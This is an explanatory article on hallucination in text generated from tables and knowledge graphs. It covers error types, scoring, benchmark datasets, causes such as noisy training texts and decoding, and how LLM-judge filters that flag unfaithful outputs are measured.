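# Hallucination in text generated from structured knowledge, and the filters used to block false statements

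## Turning structured data into text, and the ways it goes wrong

Data-to-text generation means automatically writing sentences from structured data such as tables, database records and graphs. *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (Osuji, Castro Ferreira and Davis, 2024) lists uses including weather forecasts, sports news, financial reports and health care. Online shops use data-to-text generation for product descriptions, and some chatbots use it to put stored facts into words. The program that writes the text is the generator, and the data it should express is the source data. Generators sometimes write things that the source data does not support, such as a wrong date or a winning streak that appears nowhere in the table. Researchers call this hallucination. One defence is an output filter, which passes or flags each text before anyone reads it.

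### From a table to a string

A record is a single entry in a table or database. *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (2017) gives a basketball example in which the entity is Russell Westbrook, the type is "points" and the value is 50. The same fact can be written as the triple (Russell Westbrook, points, 50), which has a subject, a relation and an object. Triples that share a subject or object link up, and a large collection of them makes a knowledge graph, with entities as its nodes and relations as its labelled links. Two large public knowledge graphs are Wikidata and DBpedia, which draws on Wikipedia.

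Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, illustrate the task with two triples, (Chopin, birthplace, Poland) and (Chopin, birth year, 1810), which become "Chopin was born in 1810 in Poland." Even here the generator has to merge two facts into one sentence and turn the nouns "birthplace" and "birth year" into the verb "was born." They also test on OpenDialKG, a collection of conversations that links each utterance to the triples it draws on, much as a chatbot would draw on a knowledge graph to answer questions.

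A language model takes text as input, so the graph first has to be written out as text. The usual method, linearisation, lists the triples one after another and puts a marker before each subject, relation and object. The model can misread this format. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, first gave GPT-5-mini a bare instruction to generate text from the graph, and the model often treated the markers as names and wrote about "Entity H" and "Entity T". Given a triple linking the footballer Abel Hernandez to Uruguay's national team by the relation "club", it wrote that Hernandez was the club. A longer prompt that explained the markers removed these errors.

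The order of the triples is also arbitrary, so one graph can yield many different strings. *Promoting Graph Awareness in Linearized Graph-to-Text Generation* (2020) reports that pretrained language models working from plain strings had already far surpassed the networks researchers once expected to need, which had the graph's structure built in.

### Five facts about Marie Curie

*XQDT* (Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent, 2026), a paper on a model fine-tuned to find mismatches between data and text, includes an example small enough to check by hand. The source data is five triples about Marie Curie. The text begins "Marie Curie was born in Krakow in 1867" and then covers her move to Paris, her research in radioactivity, and her discovery of radium with her husband Pierre Curie. Comparing the data with the text gives seven facts to label.

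| Fact | In the source data | In the text | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth place | Warsaw | Krakow | changed |
| Birth year | 1867 | 1867 | correct |
| Field | radioactivity | radioactivity | correct |
| Discovered | radium | radium | correct |
| Death year | 1934 | absent | omitted |
| Moved to | absent | Paris | added |
| Husband | absent | Pierre Curie | added |

A changed fact contradicts the source data. An omission is a fact in the source data that the text leaves out. An added fact is a statement that the source data neither contains nor implies. (In *XQDT* the corresponding labels are "incorrect", "omitted" and "extra".)

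The counts then give two scores. Precision is the share of the facts in the text that are correct, and recall is the share of the facts in the data that the text gets across correctly:

- Precision = correct / (correct + changed + added) = 3 / (3 + 1 + 2) = 0.50
- Recall = correct / (correct + changed + omitted) = 3 / (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.60

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / (0.50 + 0.60), or 0.55. A changed fact lowers both precision and recall, an added fact lowers only precision, and an omission lowers only recall. F1 alone therefore doesn't show what kind of error a text contains. If this text had one added fact and two omissions, instead of two added facts and one omission, its F1 would still be 0.55, even though it would contain one fewer invented fact.

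The labels also need a rule for when an altered statement counts as changed and when it counts as omitted. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues count a triple as changed if one of its three elements is wrong or if its subject and object are swapped. If two or more elements are wrong, they count it as omitted. For example, if the data lists Paris as the capital of France but the text gives Berlin as the capital of Germany, the French fact is omitted, and the German one fits the definition of an added fact because it has no counterpart in the data. The scoring is strict, since one wrong element makes the whole triple count as an error, where a human judge might give partial credit.

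### Faithful and true

A text is faithful if it states only what the source data states, whether or not that is true. The two facts added in the example, that Marie Curie moved to Paris and that Pierre Curie was her husband, are true but unfaithful because nothing in the five triples supports them.

Generated text can be true and still be unfaithful to its input. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave models deliberately false triples, one of which dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Meta's Llama 4 Scout changed the year to 1620, which is correct but still a faithfulness error, since the instructions were to preserve every value exactly.

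The reverse case happened in June 2017, when the *Los Angeles Times* published an automated story about a large earthquake in California and quickly retracted it. The earthquake was real but had struck in 1925. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology had been correcting its epicentre, CBS News reported, and software at the US Geological Survey (USGS) processed the correction as a new earthquake. The resulting alert gave a magnitude of 6.8 and, according to Route Fifty's *Automation error sends tremors through California* (2017), a date in June 2025. Quakebot, the newspaper's program, writes stories from these alerts. "The USGS alert was incorrect," the paper said in a tweet reproduced by Claims Journal (2017). A filter that compared the story with the alert would not have stopped it, because the error was in the alert itself.

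Researchers have to decide whether a true statement counts as an error when the source data doesn't contain it. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, acknowledge that such additions can make a text more informative, but find that most researchers treat them with caution because they can't be verified from the source. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) count them as errors in *RAGTruth*, a collection of model outputs with hand-labelled errors. An example is a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards when its record doesn't mention them. They argue that models are relatively likely to get such details wrong, partly because what a model learned in training goes out of date. They tag these statements separately so that anyone with a more relaxed standard can leave them out. They also decided that an empty field does not mean "no", so if the "outdoor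 seating" field is blank, a text that says the restaurant has none is adding information.

Much of the literature divides hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic, terms that don't cover omissions. For Ji and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one is a statement that the source can neither support nor contradict. In their basketball example, the table gives the Houston Rockets 18 wins and 5 losses. A text that gives the record as 18–4 contains an intrinsic hallucination, and a remark that the team has won six of its last seven games is extrinsic. These definitions closely match changed and added facts. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) instead distinguishes the two by where the material comes from. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent material that is in the source, and extrinsic ones ignore the source. Krakow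 can therefore be classified differently under the two definitions. It contradicts Warsaw, which makes it intrinsic for Ji and colleagues, but the name appears nowhere in the data, so the 2020 wording suggests it is extrinsic.

### The main test sets

Four collections of data and text recur in research on these errors.

- **WebNLG**, which Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues (2017), in *The WebNLG Challenge*, offered as a common benchmark, pairs sets of one to seven DBpedia triples with short texts by crowdworkers; GEM's *web_nlg*, a description of the data, puts it at about 17,000 sets and 45,000 English texts.
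- **E2E**, from *The E2E Dataset* (2017), has 50,000 crowdsourced items in which short lists of attributes, such as a restaurant's name and type of food, go with a description.
- **RotoWire**, from *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, matches the statistical tables of professional basketball games with summaries by professional writers, who mention only a selection of the numbers.
- **RAGTruth** has nearly 18,000 responses from six language models, in which annotators marked each hallucinated span; about a third are overviews of restaurants and nightlife venues, which the models wrote from Yelp business records and a few customer reviews.

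WebNLG and E2E dominate. Osuji and colleagues found each of them in 24 of the 90 papers they reviewed, against 14 for RotoWire.

### Rules, fine-tuning and prompting

The oldest generators are rule-based. People write templates with slots, and the program fills the slots from the data. Osuji and colleagues credit these generators with speed and built-in faithfulness, but every new domain needs new templates. A fine-tuned model is a pretrained language model trained further on pairs of data and text. A prompted model is a general-purpose large language model that gets only instructions and perhaps a few examples. Lango and Dušek had experts check outputs of all three kinds on 100 WebNLG inputs. A fine-tuned BART, a fairly small model from 2020, stated unsupported facts in 40 percent of its texts, and a prompted Llama 3.3 did so in 5 percent. A rule-based program, written in Python by a team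 of GPT-4.1 agents, did so in none, though with only 100 texts the true rate could still be up to about 3 percent. The program and Llama each left facts out in 6 percent of texts.

However, a rule-based system can still hallucinate if its rules are poorly written. In an earlier experiment, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025), a language model wrote the rules using, in part, machine-written reference texts, and the resulting system produced more major hallucinations than a prompted model. The paper's hypothesis is that errors in the references and in the rules accumulated.

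Fine-tuned and prompted models also differ in the kind of error they make. Priyanka and colleagues annotated texts that two models generated from the same 110 WebNLG graphs. One was a fine-tuned T5-large, and the other was a prompted Nemotron-3-Ultra, a 2026-era model several hundred times larger. They found 14 unfaithful texts from T5-large and 9 from Nemotron, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But all nine of Nemotron's unfaithful texts added facts that weren't in the graph, while T5-large mostly garbled names and values or got relations wrong.

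### Measuring an output filter

An output filter can be a model trained for the job, as the *XQDT* verifier is, or an LLM judge, which is a large language model prompted to assess another model's output. Four measures describe how well it works:

- The catch rate is the share of wrong statements that the filter flags. Many papers call it recall.
- The false alarm rate is the share of correct statements that it flags.
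- Flag precision is the share of flagged statements that really are wrong.
- Coverage is the share of inputs for which the system still releases a text after filtering.

The same measures work for whole texts as well as single statements. Priyanka and colleagues used two LLM judges to score generators, but their counts also show how the judges would perform as filters. Of T5-large's 110 texts, 14 were unfaithful and the other 96 were faithful.

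| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Texts flagged | 21 | 14 |
| Flagged texts that were wrong | 11 | 11 |
| Catch rate | 11/14 = 79% | 11/14 = 79% |
| False alarm rate | 10/96 = 10% | 3/96 = 3% |
| Flag precision | 11/21 = 52% | 11/14 = 79% |
| Coverage, if the system withholds every flagged text | 89/110 = 81% | 96/110 = 87% |

Both judges would catch eleven unfaithful texts and miss three, reducing the share of unfaithful texts from 13 percent before filtering to a little over 3 percent of those released. DeepSeek would also block ten faithful texts, while GLM would block only three. The share of flagged texts that are actually unfaithful is therefore 52 percent for DeepSeek and 79 percent for GLM. These figures depend on how often the generator makes mistakes as well as on the filter, so neither would carry over to a generator that makes fewer.

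Catching eleven of only fourteen wrong texts is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 50 to 95 percent. The estimate is probably also too high. The annotator who settled disputed cases could see the judges' explanations, and errors that both people and judges missed were not counted, so Priyanka and colleagues treat their recall figures as upper bounds.

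## Why a model writes facts that the data does not contain

Fine-tuned and prompted data-to-text models add facts that are not in their input, even though the input contains every fact they need. Some learn to do this from training texts that contain more than their data. Because a model generates text word by word, it can also begin a sentence that needs a detail the data doesn't give, and may then supply one from its earlier training. The evidence is strongest for training texts as a cause, because researchers can change the texts, retrain the model and count the errors again.

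### Training texts that say more than their data

For *Ontology-Free General-Domain Knowledge Graph-to-Text Generation Dataset Synthesis using Large Language Model*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare texts with their paired triples. One item pairs a single triple, (Benedito de Lira, birth place, Alagoas), with a three-sentence biography. The biography gives his date of birth, describes him as a Brazilian politician and lists his years in the Federal Senate and as a deputy, but it doesn't say that he was born in Alagoas.

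Fine-tuning on such a pair teaches the model to produce the whole biography from the one triple. Training adjusts the model to give the training texts a higher probability. For source data x and a text with the words y₁, y₂, …, y_T, it maximises the log-likelihood:

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log p(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁, x)

The training loss includes a term for every word in the reference text, whether or not the input data supports that word. Suppose the reference text calls someone a "politician" but the input triple doesn't mention politics. A model that gives "politician" a low probability for that reason gets a worse score than a model that gives it a high one.

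Suppose 100 training texts begin with a name and "died in Brisbane", and the data never includes an age. Sixty of the texts then give the person's age, and forty stop there. If q is the probability that the model assigns to adding an age, the log-likelihood of these choices is 60 ln q + 40 ln(1 − q). It peaks at about −67, when q = 0.6. A nearly faithful model, with q = 0.01, scores about −277. Training therefore pushes the model to add an age as often as the training texts do.

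The trained generator may add ages even more often than the training texts do. Because 60 percent of those texts give an age, the generator assigns a probability of 0.6 to adding one and 0.4 to leaving it out. If it always picks the most probable next word, it will add an age every time.

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2023) report an example in *Hallucination Mitigation in Natural Language Generation from Large-Scale Open-Domain Knowledge Graphs*. Their model received one triple, (Arthur Morry, place of death, Brisbane), and generated "Arthur Morry died in Brisbane, Queensland, aged 79." The triple contains neither the state nor the age, and Shi and colleagues list the age among the model's fabrications.

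### How much the training texts add

Crowdworkers wrote the WebNLG texts from the triples, so the texts rarely add anything. Larger collections mostly come from automatic matching, in which a program takes an existing sentence and looks for triples that connect the entities in it. Knowledge graphs are incomplete, so many facts in the sentence have no triple to match.

Shi and colleagues built GraphNarrative in this way, drawing about 8.7 million pairs from Wikipedia sentences and the knowledge graph Freebase. Three annotators checked 100 pairs and found that the average sentence mentioned 1.16 entities and 1.34 relations that were missing from its graph. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph to Text Generation with Large Language Models*, had two annotators check the same collection and found averages of only 0.62 entities and 0.74 relations. The gap shows how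 much these counts depend on the sample and the annotators, so it is safer to compare collections using figures from one team.

| Collection | Added entities per pair (He and colleagues) | Added relations per pair (He and colleagues) | Triples missing from the text (Kim and colleagues) | Text that the triples don't support (Kim and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphNarrative | 0.62 | 0.74 | – | – |
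| EventNarrative | 0.69 | 0.70 | – | – |
| TekGen | 0.84 | 0.92 | 28% | 41% |
| GenWiki | – | – | 58% | 65% |
| WebNLG | – | – | 2% | 1% |

The percentages come from five people who each judged the same 30 pairs per collection. Their estimates of the unsupported text varied widely, ranging from 35 to 78 percent for GenWiki. Kim and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge 1,000 pairs from each collection. Its estimates were 49 percent for GenWiki, 37 percent for TekGen and 6 percent for WebNLG, which puts the collections in the same order as the human estimates.

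The builders of these collections knew about the problem. *EventNarrative* (2021), which introduced the collection of that name, describes a rule that keeps only sentences that mention at least two entities from the graph. The rule removes sentences that have little to do with the data, but it keeps a sentence that mentions two entities from the graph and a third that isn't in it, which may be why the annotators still found added material.

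Collections of human conversations have the same problem. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) examined three collections in which one speaker gets a passage of background knowledge and should draw on it. The source is prose rather than triples, but the training method is the same. Two linguists labelled 200 human responses from each collection and 200 from each of three models fine-tuned on that collection. The table gives the share of responses that were at least partly unsupported.

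| | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responses | 62% | 67% | 64% |
| GPT-2 | 81% | 82% | 79% |
| DoHA | 69% | 73% | 78% |
| CTRL | 36% | 67% | 65% |

GPT-2 and DoHA hallucinated more than the people they learned from, roughly as the Brisbane example would lead us to expect. CTRL, which is trained to favour supported statements, hallucinated far less on Wizard of Wikipedia, but 42 percent of its responses there ignored the conversation, and most of those copied large chunks of the passage. The figures overstate the problem for data-to-text generation because Dziri and colleagues count opinions and personal experiences as hallucinations, and these made up more than half of the hallucinated human responses in each collection.

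### Changing the training texts

A model's errors could resemble those in its training data and still have another cause. Obaid ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues (2023) tested the link directly in *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization*. They fine-tuned the language model T5 on Autochart, a collection of chart descriptions with no unsupported statements, and found no hallucinations in 50 outputs. They then inserted sentences invented by GPT-2 at random places in the training texts and fine-tuned T5 again. This time, 27 of the 50 outputs contained facts that the data did not contain. The invented sentences also made 43 of the 50 outputs repetitive, so they were more disruptive than the ordinary noise in a collection.

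The same team also ran the reverse experiment on a noisy collection of chart summaries. They used an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another, to discard sentences that the chart data didn't support. Outputs with added facts fell from 18 of 50 to 4. The classifier handled only 69 of 100 checked summaries correctly, which helps to explain the four that remained. Cleaning also made the texts shorter, and 28 percent of the new outputs were a single sentence.

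Shi and colleagues shorten sentences instead of discarding them. Their program works out the grammatical structure of each sentence, finds the words that connect the entities in the triples, and removes everything before the first of these words and after the last. One Wikipedia sentence describes FlyBack as backup software for Linux, based on Git and modelled loosely on Apple's Time Machine. The graph doesn't contain Apple or Time Machine, so the program ends the sentence at "Git".

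Trimming reduced the added entities in the GraphNarrative texts from 1.16 to 0.31 per pair. After T5-large was retrained on the trimmed texts, the entities it added fell from 1.64 to 0.26, and the relations it added fell from 1.36 to 0.30. It also left out more relations (0.37, up from 0.24), and its grammar became slightly worse. For Arthur Morry, the retrained model wrote only that he died in Brisbane.

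An older experiment shows most clearly the harm that cleaning the data can do. In *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021) used WikiBio, which pairs the fact boxes of 728,321 Wikipedia biographies with the articles' first sentences. They scored each important word by whether it appears in the fact box or often occurs with the box's entries elsewhere in the collection, and they counted words with low scores as unsupported.

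They then trained recurrent networks, which preceded today's language models, in several ways. One network trained on the original sentences, and another trained on sentences from which the program had deleted the unsupported words. A third trained on all the words but had three parallel decoders, for content, hallucination and fluency. During training, supported words activated the content decoder and unsupported words activated the hallucination decoder. When the model generated text, the hallucination decoder had a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.4 for content and 0.5 for fluency.

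| | Unsupported words | Average length in words | Texts that people rated factual | Table entries expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | 23.82% | 19.2 | 32.0% | 4.47 |
| Ordinary training | 4.20% | 13.8 | – | – |
| Filtered training data | 0.74% | 12.0 | 86.1% | 4.07 |
| Word-level control | 1.43% | 14.6 | 76.6% | 4.46 |

Filtering gave the lowest rate of unsupported words, but the model left out more of the table's entries. For Wayne R. Dynes, whose table gives a birth date and the occupations professor, historian and encyclopedist, it wrote only that Dynes is a professor. On ToTTo, a noisier collection of Wikipedia tables, people rated 29 percent of its texts as at least mostly fluent, compared with 91 percent for word-level control. Deleting words had left many training sentences incomplete, so the model learned to write incomplete sentences.

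The rates of unsupported words are probably too low, since the scoring found only about 60 percent of the words that people marked as unsupported. It probably also misses a model's most typical additions, because a word that often accompanies similar tables gets a high score even when the table in question doesn't support it. For example, the model with word-level control called Dynes American, although his table gives no nationality. Two of the methods used the same scores to prepare their training data, so measuring the results with those scores favours them. Still, human raters also found that filtering gave the most factual texts but lost content.

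However, noisy training pairs can't account for every added fact. Nemotron-3-Ultra added facts in 9 of 110 texts, although it had no fine-tuning on pairs of data and text. Priyanka and colleagues gave it three worked examples in each prompt, all from WebNLG, which has almost no unsupported text. T5-large, which they fine-tuned on thousands of WebNLG pairs, added facts in only 3 of the 110. The counts are small, but fine-tuning on clean pairs may reduce a general-purpose model's existing tendency to add facts.

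### One word at a time

A language model writes text from left to right. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word, given the input and the words so far, then picks one. It doesn't first check whether the data contains the facts needed to finish the sentence.

Shi and colleagues quote an earlier model's output that shows the consequence. The input had two triples, which gave Neff Maiava's birth and death dates. The model wrote: "Neff Maiava (1 May 1924 - 21 April 2018) was an Albanian actor." The name and dates match the input, but Maiava was an American Samoan wrestler. The sentence begins like the first line of a Wikipedia biography, so the only natural continuation after "was an" is a nationality or an occupation, and "an" limits the choice to words that begin with a vowel sound.

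The probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1, however little the data contains. Suppose that after "was an" the model gives "American" a probability of 0.3 and spreads the rest over dozens of other words. No word has much support, but one of them will still appear in the text, and the reader can't see that the choice was close to arbitrary. The model could safely have written "Neff Maiava lived from 1 May 1924 to 21 April 2018" and stopped there, but it could no longer do so once it had written "was an".

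In another case, the model had no new name to complete its sentence with. Shi and colleagues trained a version of T5-large on untrimmed sentences. Given a single triple that places the US Naval Academy in Annapolis, this model began with the Second World War and wrote that the academy "was renamed". It then gave the old name as the new one and repeated the claim.

Dziri and colleagues suggest that the way models are trained makes such errors worse. During training, a model predicts each word of a reference text from the reference words before it. When it generates text, it predicts each word from the words it has already written, some of which may be wrong. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Because the model has not been trained to recover from its own mistakes, an early wrong word may lead to further errors.

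How a model picks words may also matter. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, while sampling picks at random among several probable ones. Dziri and colleagues conjecture that the most probable response is often the correct one, and that sampling makes errors more likely by departing from it. That would hold for a model trained on clean texts. In the Brisbane example, however, the most probable continuation is the unsupported one, and sampling would stop after "Brisbane" 40 percent of the time. Dziri and colleagues left the separate effects of exposure bias and sampling to future work, so the case that decoding causes hallucination relies more on examples and reasoning than the case that noisy training texts do.

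### Facts from earlier training

A language model is trained on a huge amount of general text before anyone fine-tunes or prompts it. *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs* (2023) points out that a model's skill with language stems partly from the facts in that text. The skill and the facts are hard to separate. For example, a model that has learned to continue "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw" has learned both that a place name fits there and where Curie was born.

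Memory can therefore supply the details that a sentence needs. It can also add meaning to a relation already in the data. In the outputs that Priyanka and colleagues studied, "largest city" became "county seat", and "language" became "official language". Each new phrase is closely associated with the original and may well be true, but it makes a stronger or different claim. Memory can also override the data, as when Llama 4 Scout corrected the false date of the Battle of White Mountain.

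A model is more likely to rely on memory when its input has gaps. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that an older input format for charts left out the title, and they suspected that the model then named entities from memory. When they restored the title, the average contradiction score from an automatic metric fell from 68 to 24 out of 100. The score for statements the metric classed as neutral, which can include added facts, rose from 27 to 52. The title seems to have helped the model write about the right subject, but not to have stopped it from embellishing.

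### A lower bound for arbitrary facts

If models fill gaps in the data from memory, their accuracy depends on what they can learn from training text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can't work out a person's birthday from other information, so it has to guess if the date didn't appear in its training text.

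The argument assumes an idealised world:

- The training data is a random sample of true statements, with no errors.
- True statements are rare among the plausible ones. Each person has one birthday and 364 plausible wrong ones.
- Among the statements that training never included, each is equally likely to be true.
- The model is calibrated, so its probabilities match how often statements occur. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), an experimental test of the theory, compares this to a weather forecaster whose "30% rain" days turn out rainy about 30 percent of the time.

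Under these assumptions, the share of false statements in freely generated text satisfies roughly:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small error terms

The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the share of facts seen only once to estimate how likely the next fact is to be new. A large share suggests that many other facts have not appeared yet. For example, suppose a corpus contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are about people whose birthdays are stated only once. The estimated chance that another true statement from the same source would give a birthday missing from the corpus is 2,000 / 10,000, or 20 percent.

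A calibrated model has to reflect this, so about 20 percent of the birthdays it generates will be ones it never saw. For each of these people, 365 dates are equally plausible, so 364 out of 365 guesses will be wrong. In 1,000 generated birthdays, about 200 are new and about 199 are false. The model could avoid these errors by generating only birthdays from the corpus. It would then give new birthdays a probability of zero instead of the 20 percent that calibration requires, so its miscalibration would be 20 percent and the lower bound on its hallucination rate would drop to zero.

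*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) extends the argument to models that answer prompts, and to errors in general. It divides all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and compares generating a text with the simpler task of judging whether a given text is valid. It shows that the error rate in generation is at least roughly twice the error rate in judging, so a model that can't tell right birthdays from wrong ones will also produce wrong ones. As an illustration, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular language models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year. The analysis doesn't depend on next-word prediction or on any particular kind of neural network.

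The bound has well-known limits, some of which Kalai and Vempala set out. It does not explain errors on facts that appear many times in training, such as the titles of famous books, or on facts that follow rules, such as sums. Models make both kinds of error, so there must be other causes.

*Innovation* (2026) notes that one version of the bound has an error term that grows with the size of the corpus, until the bound no longer guarantees any errors. This happens once n exceeds U/K − 1, where n is the number of training statements, U is the number of possible statements that training didn't include, and K describes how sparse the true ones are. If U is 10 million and K is 10, that takes about a million training statements. Kalai and Vempala avoid the problem with a further assumption about how probabilities spread over the unseen statements. They also allow some unseen statements to be more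 likely than others, by up to a fixed factor, which is more realistic for many facts. For example, a person's name is a clue to their nationality but hardly to their birthday.

Whether a model should be calibrated is also open to question. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* reports that deliberately miscalibrating models to concentrate their probability on well-learned facts reduced hallucination. The bound is better read as a trade-off between matching the distribution of real text and avoiding false statements than as proof that every model must hallucinate.

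In data-to-text generation, the bound sets no minimum on added facts, because the source data already contains the facts and a generator that only puts them into words never has to recall an arbitrary one. The bound becomes relevant once the generator has started on a detail that the data lacks. It then helps to predict how likely that detail is to be false.

### When a common fact displaces a rare one

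A model may fail to use a fact even if the fact appeared more than once in its training data. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang et al., 2025) studies cases in which a model has learned both a common and a rare association, and produces the common one when the rare one is correct. For example, a model trained on a few articles about a chemist and thousands about a footballer with a similar name may write "footballer" when given the chemist's name and the words "is a".

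They found that the rate of such errors rises linearly with the logarithm of the common fact's popularity relative to the rarer fact. If the error rate rises ten percentage points when the common fact goes from twice as many mentions to 20 times as many, it rises about ten more when the ratio goes from 20 to 200. The error rate also rises linearly with the logarithm of the common knowledge's relative length and of the model's size.

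Overshadowing affects facts that were in the training data, so it can cause errors even where the Kalai–Vempala bound, which concerns facts missing from that data, predicts none. It could explain "county seat", since texts that describe the largest city in an American county very often then call it the county seat. No one has tested this case, and ordinary paraphrasing could produce the same words.

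### Famous and obscure entities

These mechanisms explain why an added fact is more often true when it concerns a famous entity. The sentence about Arthur Morry adds a fact about a well-known city and one about a little-known man. "Queensland" is true, and Brisbane and Queensland will have appeared together many times in a model's training data. Few texts could have contained Morry's age at death, so the model probably wrote "79" because it is a common number in that position in a sentence. The facts added in the previous section's example, Marie Curie's move to Paris and her marriage to Pierre Curie, are as likely to be true as "Queensland".

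A model can add a fact by recalling it or by guessing. Let k be the probability that the model has learned a fact and retrieves it, and let g be the probability that a guess is right. A fact it adds is then true with probability k + (1 − k)g. Suppose k is 0.95 for the ages of famous people and 0.05 for those of obscure people, and one guess in 30 is right. The ages it adds would be true about 95 percent of the time for famous people and 8 percent for obscure people.

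Whether an added fact is true depends on the type of fact as well as the person's fame. If a guess at someone's nationality is right 40 percent of the time because "American" is common in the collection, added nationalities would be true for 43 percent of the obscure people, even though the model still recalls the nationality of only 5 percent. The Wikipedia sentence about Wayne Dynes calls him American, so the model that added the word was right, whether it recalled the fact or guessed.

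A model may also attribute a celebrity's career to an obscure person with the same name, because the name is more commonly associated with the celebrity. The added fact is true of the celebrity, so a reader who looks up the name may find sources that appear to confirm it.

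## Inputs on which errors concentrate

A generator that makes mistakes in 10 percent of its texts overall may make them in 3 percent for one kind of input and 30 percent for another. Mistakes are more common when the input contains many facts or contradicts what the model learned in training, when a relation's name is ambiguous, when values are missing, and when the text has to compare or add numbers. Relations absent from the training data also used to cause very high error rates, but systems built on large language models mostly handle them well.

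### Inputs with many facts

Priyanka and colleagues ran six generators on the 1,862 graphs of a WebNLG test set. They fine-tuned T5-large and the newer T5-Gemma2, and prompted the other four. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, checked each text for unsupported facts, wrong names or values, and wrong relations. A text with any of these errors counts as a faithfulness failure. The judge separately checked whether each of the graph's triples appeared in the text.

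| Generator | Failures, all graphs | Failures, 1–2 triples | Failures, 4–7 triples | Texts missing a triple, 1–2 triples | Texts missing a triple, 4–7 triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma2 (fine-tuned) | 23% | 9% | 38% | 3% | 27% |
| T5-large (fine-tuned) | 18% | 8% | 26% | 3% | 27% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 10% | 6% | 13% | 1% | 5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 9% | 4% | 12% | 1% | 4% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 9% | 5% | 12% | 1% | 6% |
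| Gemma-4-31B | 5% | 3% | 5% | 1% | 5% |

Graphs with four or more triples make up 36 percent of the test set but account for 55 percent of T5-large's failures. The second judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, flagged fewer texts, but failures still rose with graph size, from 5 to 19 percent for T5-large and from 2 to 5 percent for Nemotron. Gemma's rise is small enough to be due to chance. Both judges usually miss added facts, so the failure rates mostly reflect changed facts.

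Failure rates rise with the number of facts partly because each fact is another chance for error. If a generator gets each fact wrong with probability p, independently of the others, a text with n facts contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. DeepSeek found a failure in 2.6 percent of Nemotron's one-triple texts. From that rate, the formula predicts failures in 12.3 percent of five-triple texts, and the measured rate is 12.5 percent. The other three prompted models have lower failure rates than the formula predicts.

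The fine-tuned models do worse. T5-large and T5-Gemma2 both fail on 4.6 percent of single triples. If each triple failed independently at that rate, 21 percent of five-triple inputs would fail, but 31 percent do for T5-large and 40 percent for T5-Gemma2. The models therefore get each fact wrong more often when it comes with others. Of the T5-large texts that failed, 45 percent failed all three checks, compared with 23 percent for Nemotron.

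Seven triples is a small input by commercial standards. *T2R-bench* (2025), a test of reports that models write from industrial tables, notes that a very large table can exceed the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The model then never receives some of the columns.

### Facts that contradict the model's memory

A model's memory can override its input, as happened when Llama 4 Scout corrected the false date of a battle. The largest test of this effect with human raters is a 2024 shared task, in which several research teams ran their systems on the same data. GEM, an initiative for evaluating text generation, organised it. Mille, Sedoc and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation and Summarization*, explain how they made three versions of each input:

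- **Factual:** the original triples, such as (Barack Obama, birth year, 1961).
- **Swapped:** the same relations, but with each name or value replaced by another of the same type, as in (Lady Gaga, birth year, 1961).
- **Invented:** the same relations with names and values made up by a language model, as in (Wonyer Lator, birth year, 4397).

Half of the inputs came from WebNLG. The other half were new sets of Wikidata triples about people, with 74 relations that don't occur in WebNLG. This gave six test sets, and the organisers sampled 180 inputs from each.

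In *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025), at least two people scored each text from 1 to 7 on four criteria, including whether it contained only information from the input. The table gives the scores on that criterion for the six systems that covered all the English test sets. The last column shows how much the average score from four LLM judges changed between factual and swapped inputs.

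| System | Method | Factual | Swapped | Invented | Change when swapped, people | Change when swapped, LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | prompted Mixtral | 5.88 | 5.33 | 5.76 | −0.55 | −0.20 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | fine-tuned Mistral, in steps | 5.82 | 5.54 | 5.43 | −0.28 | −0.08 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | fine-tuned Mistral | 5.52 | 5.09 | 5.32 | −0.43 | −0.19 |
| OSU-CompLing | fine-tuned Llama 2 | 4.91 | 4.49 | 4.28 | −0.42 | −0.11 |
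| DCU-NLG-Small | rules, then rewriting by T5 | 4.63 | 4.06 | 4.24 | −0.57 | −0.17 |
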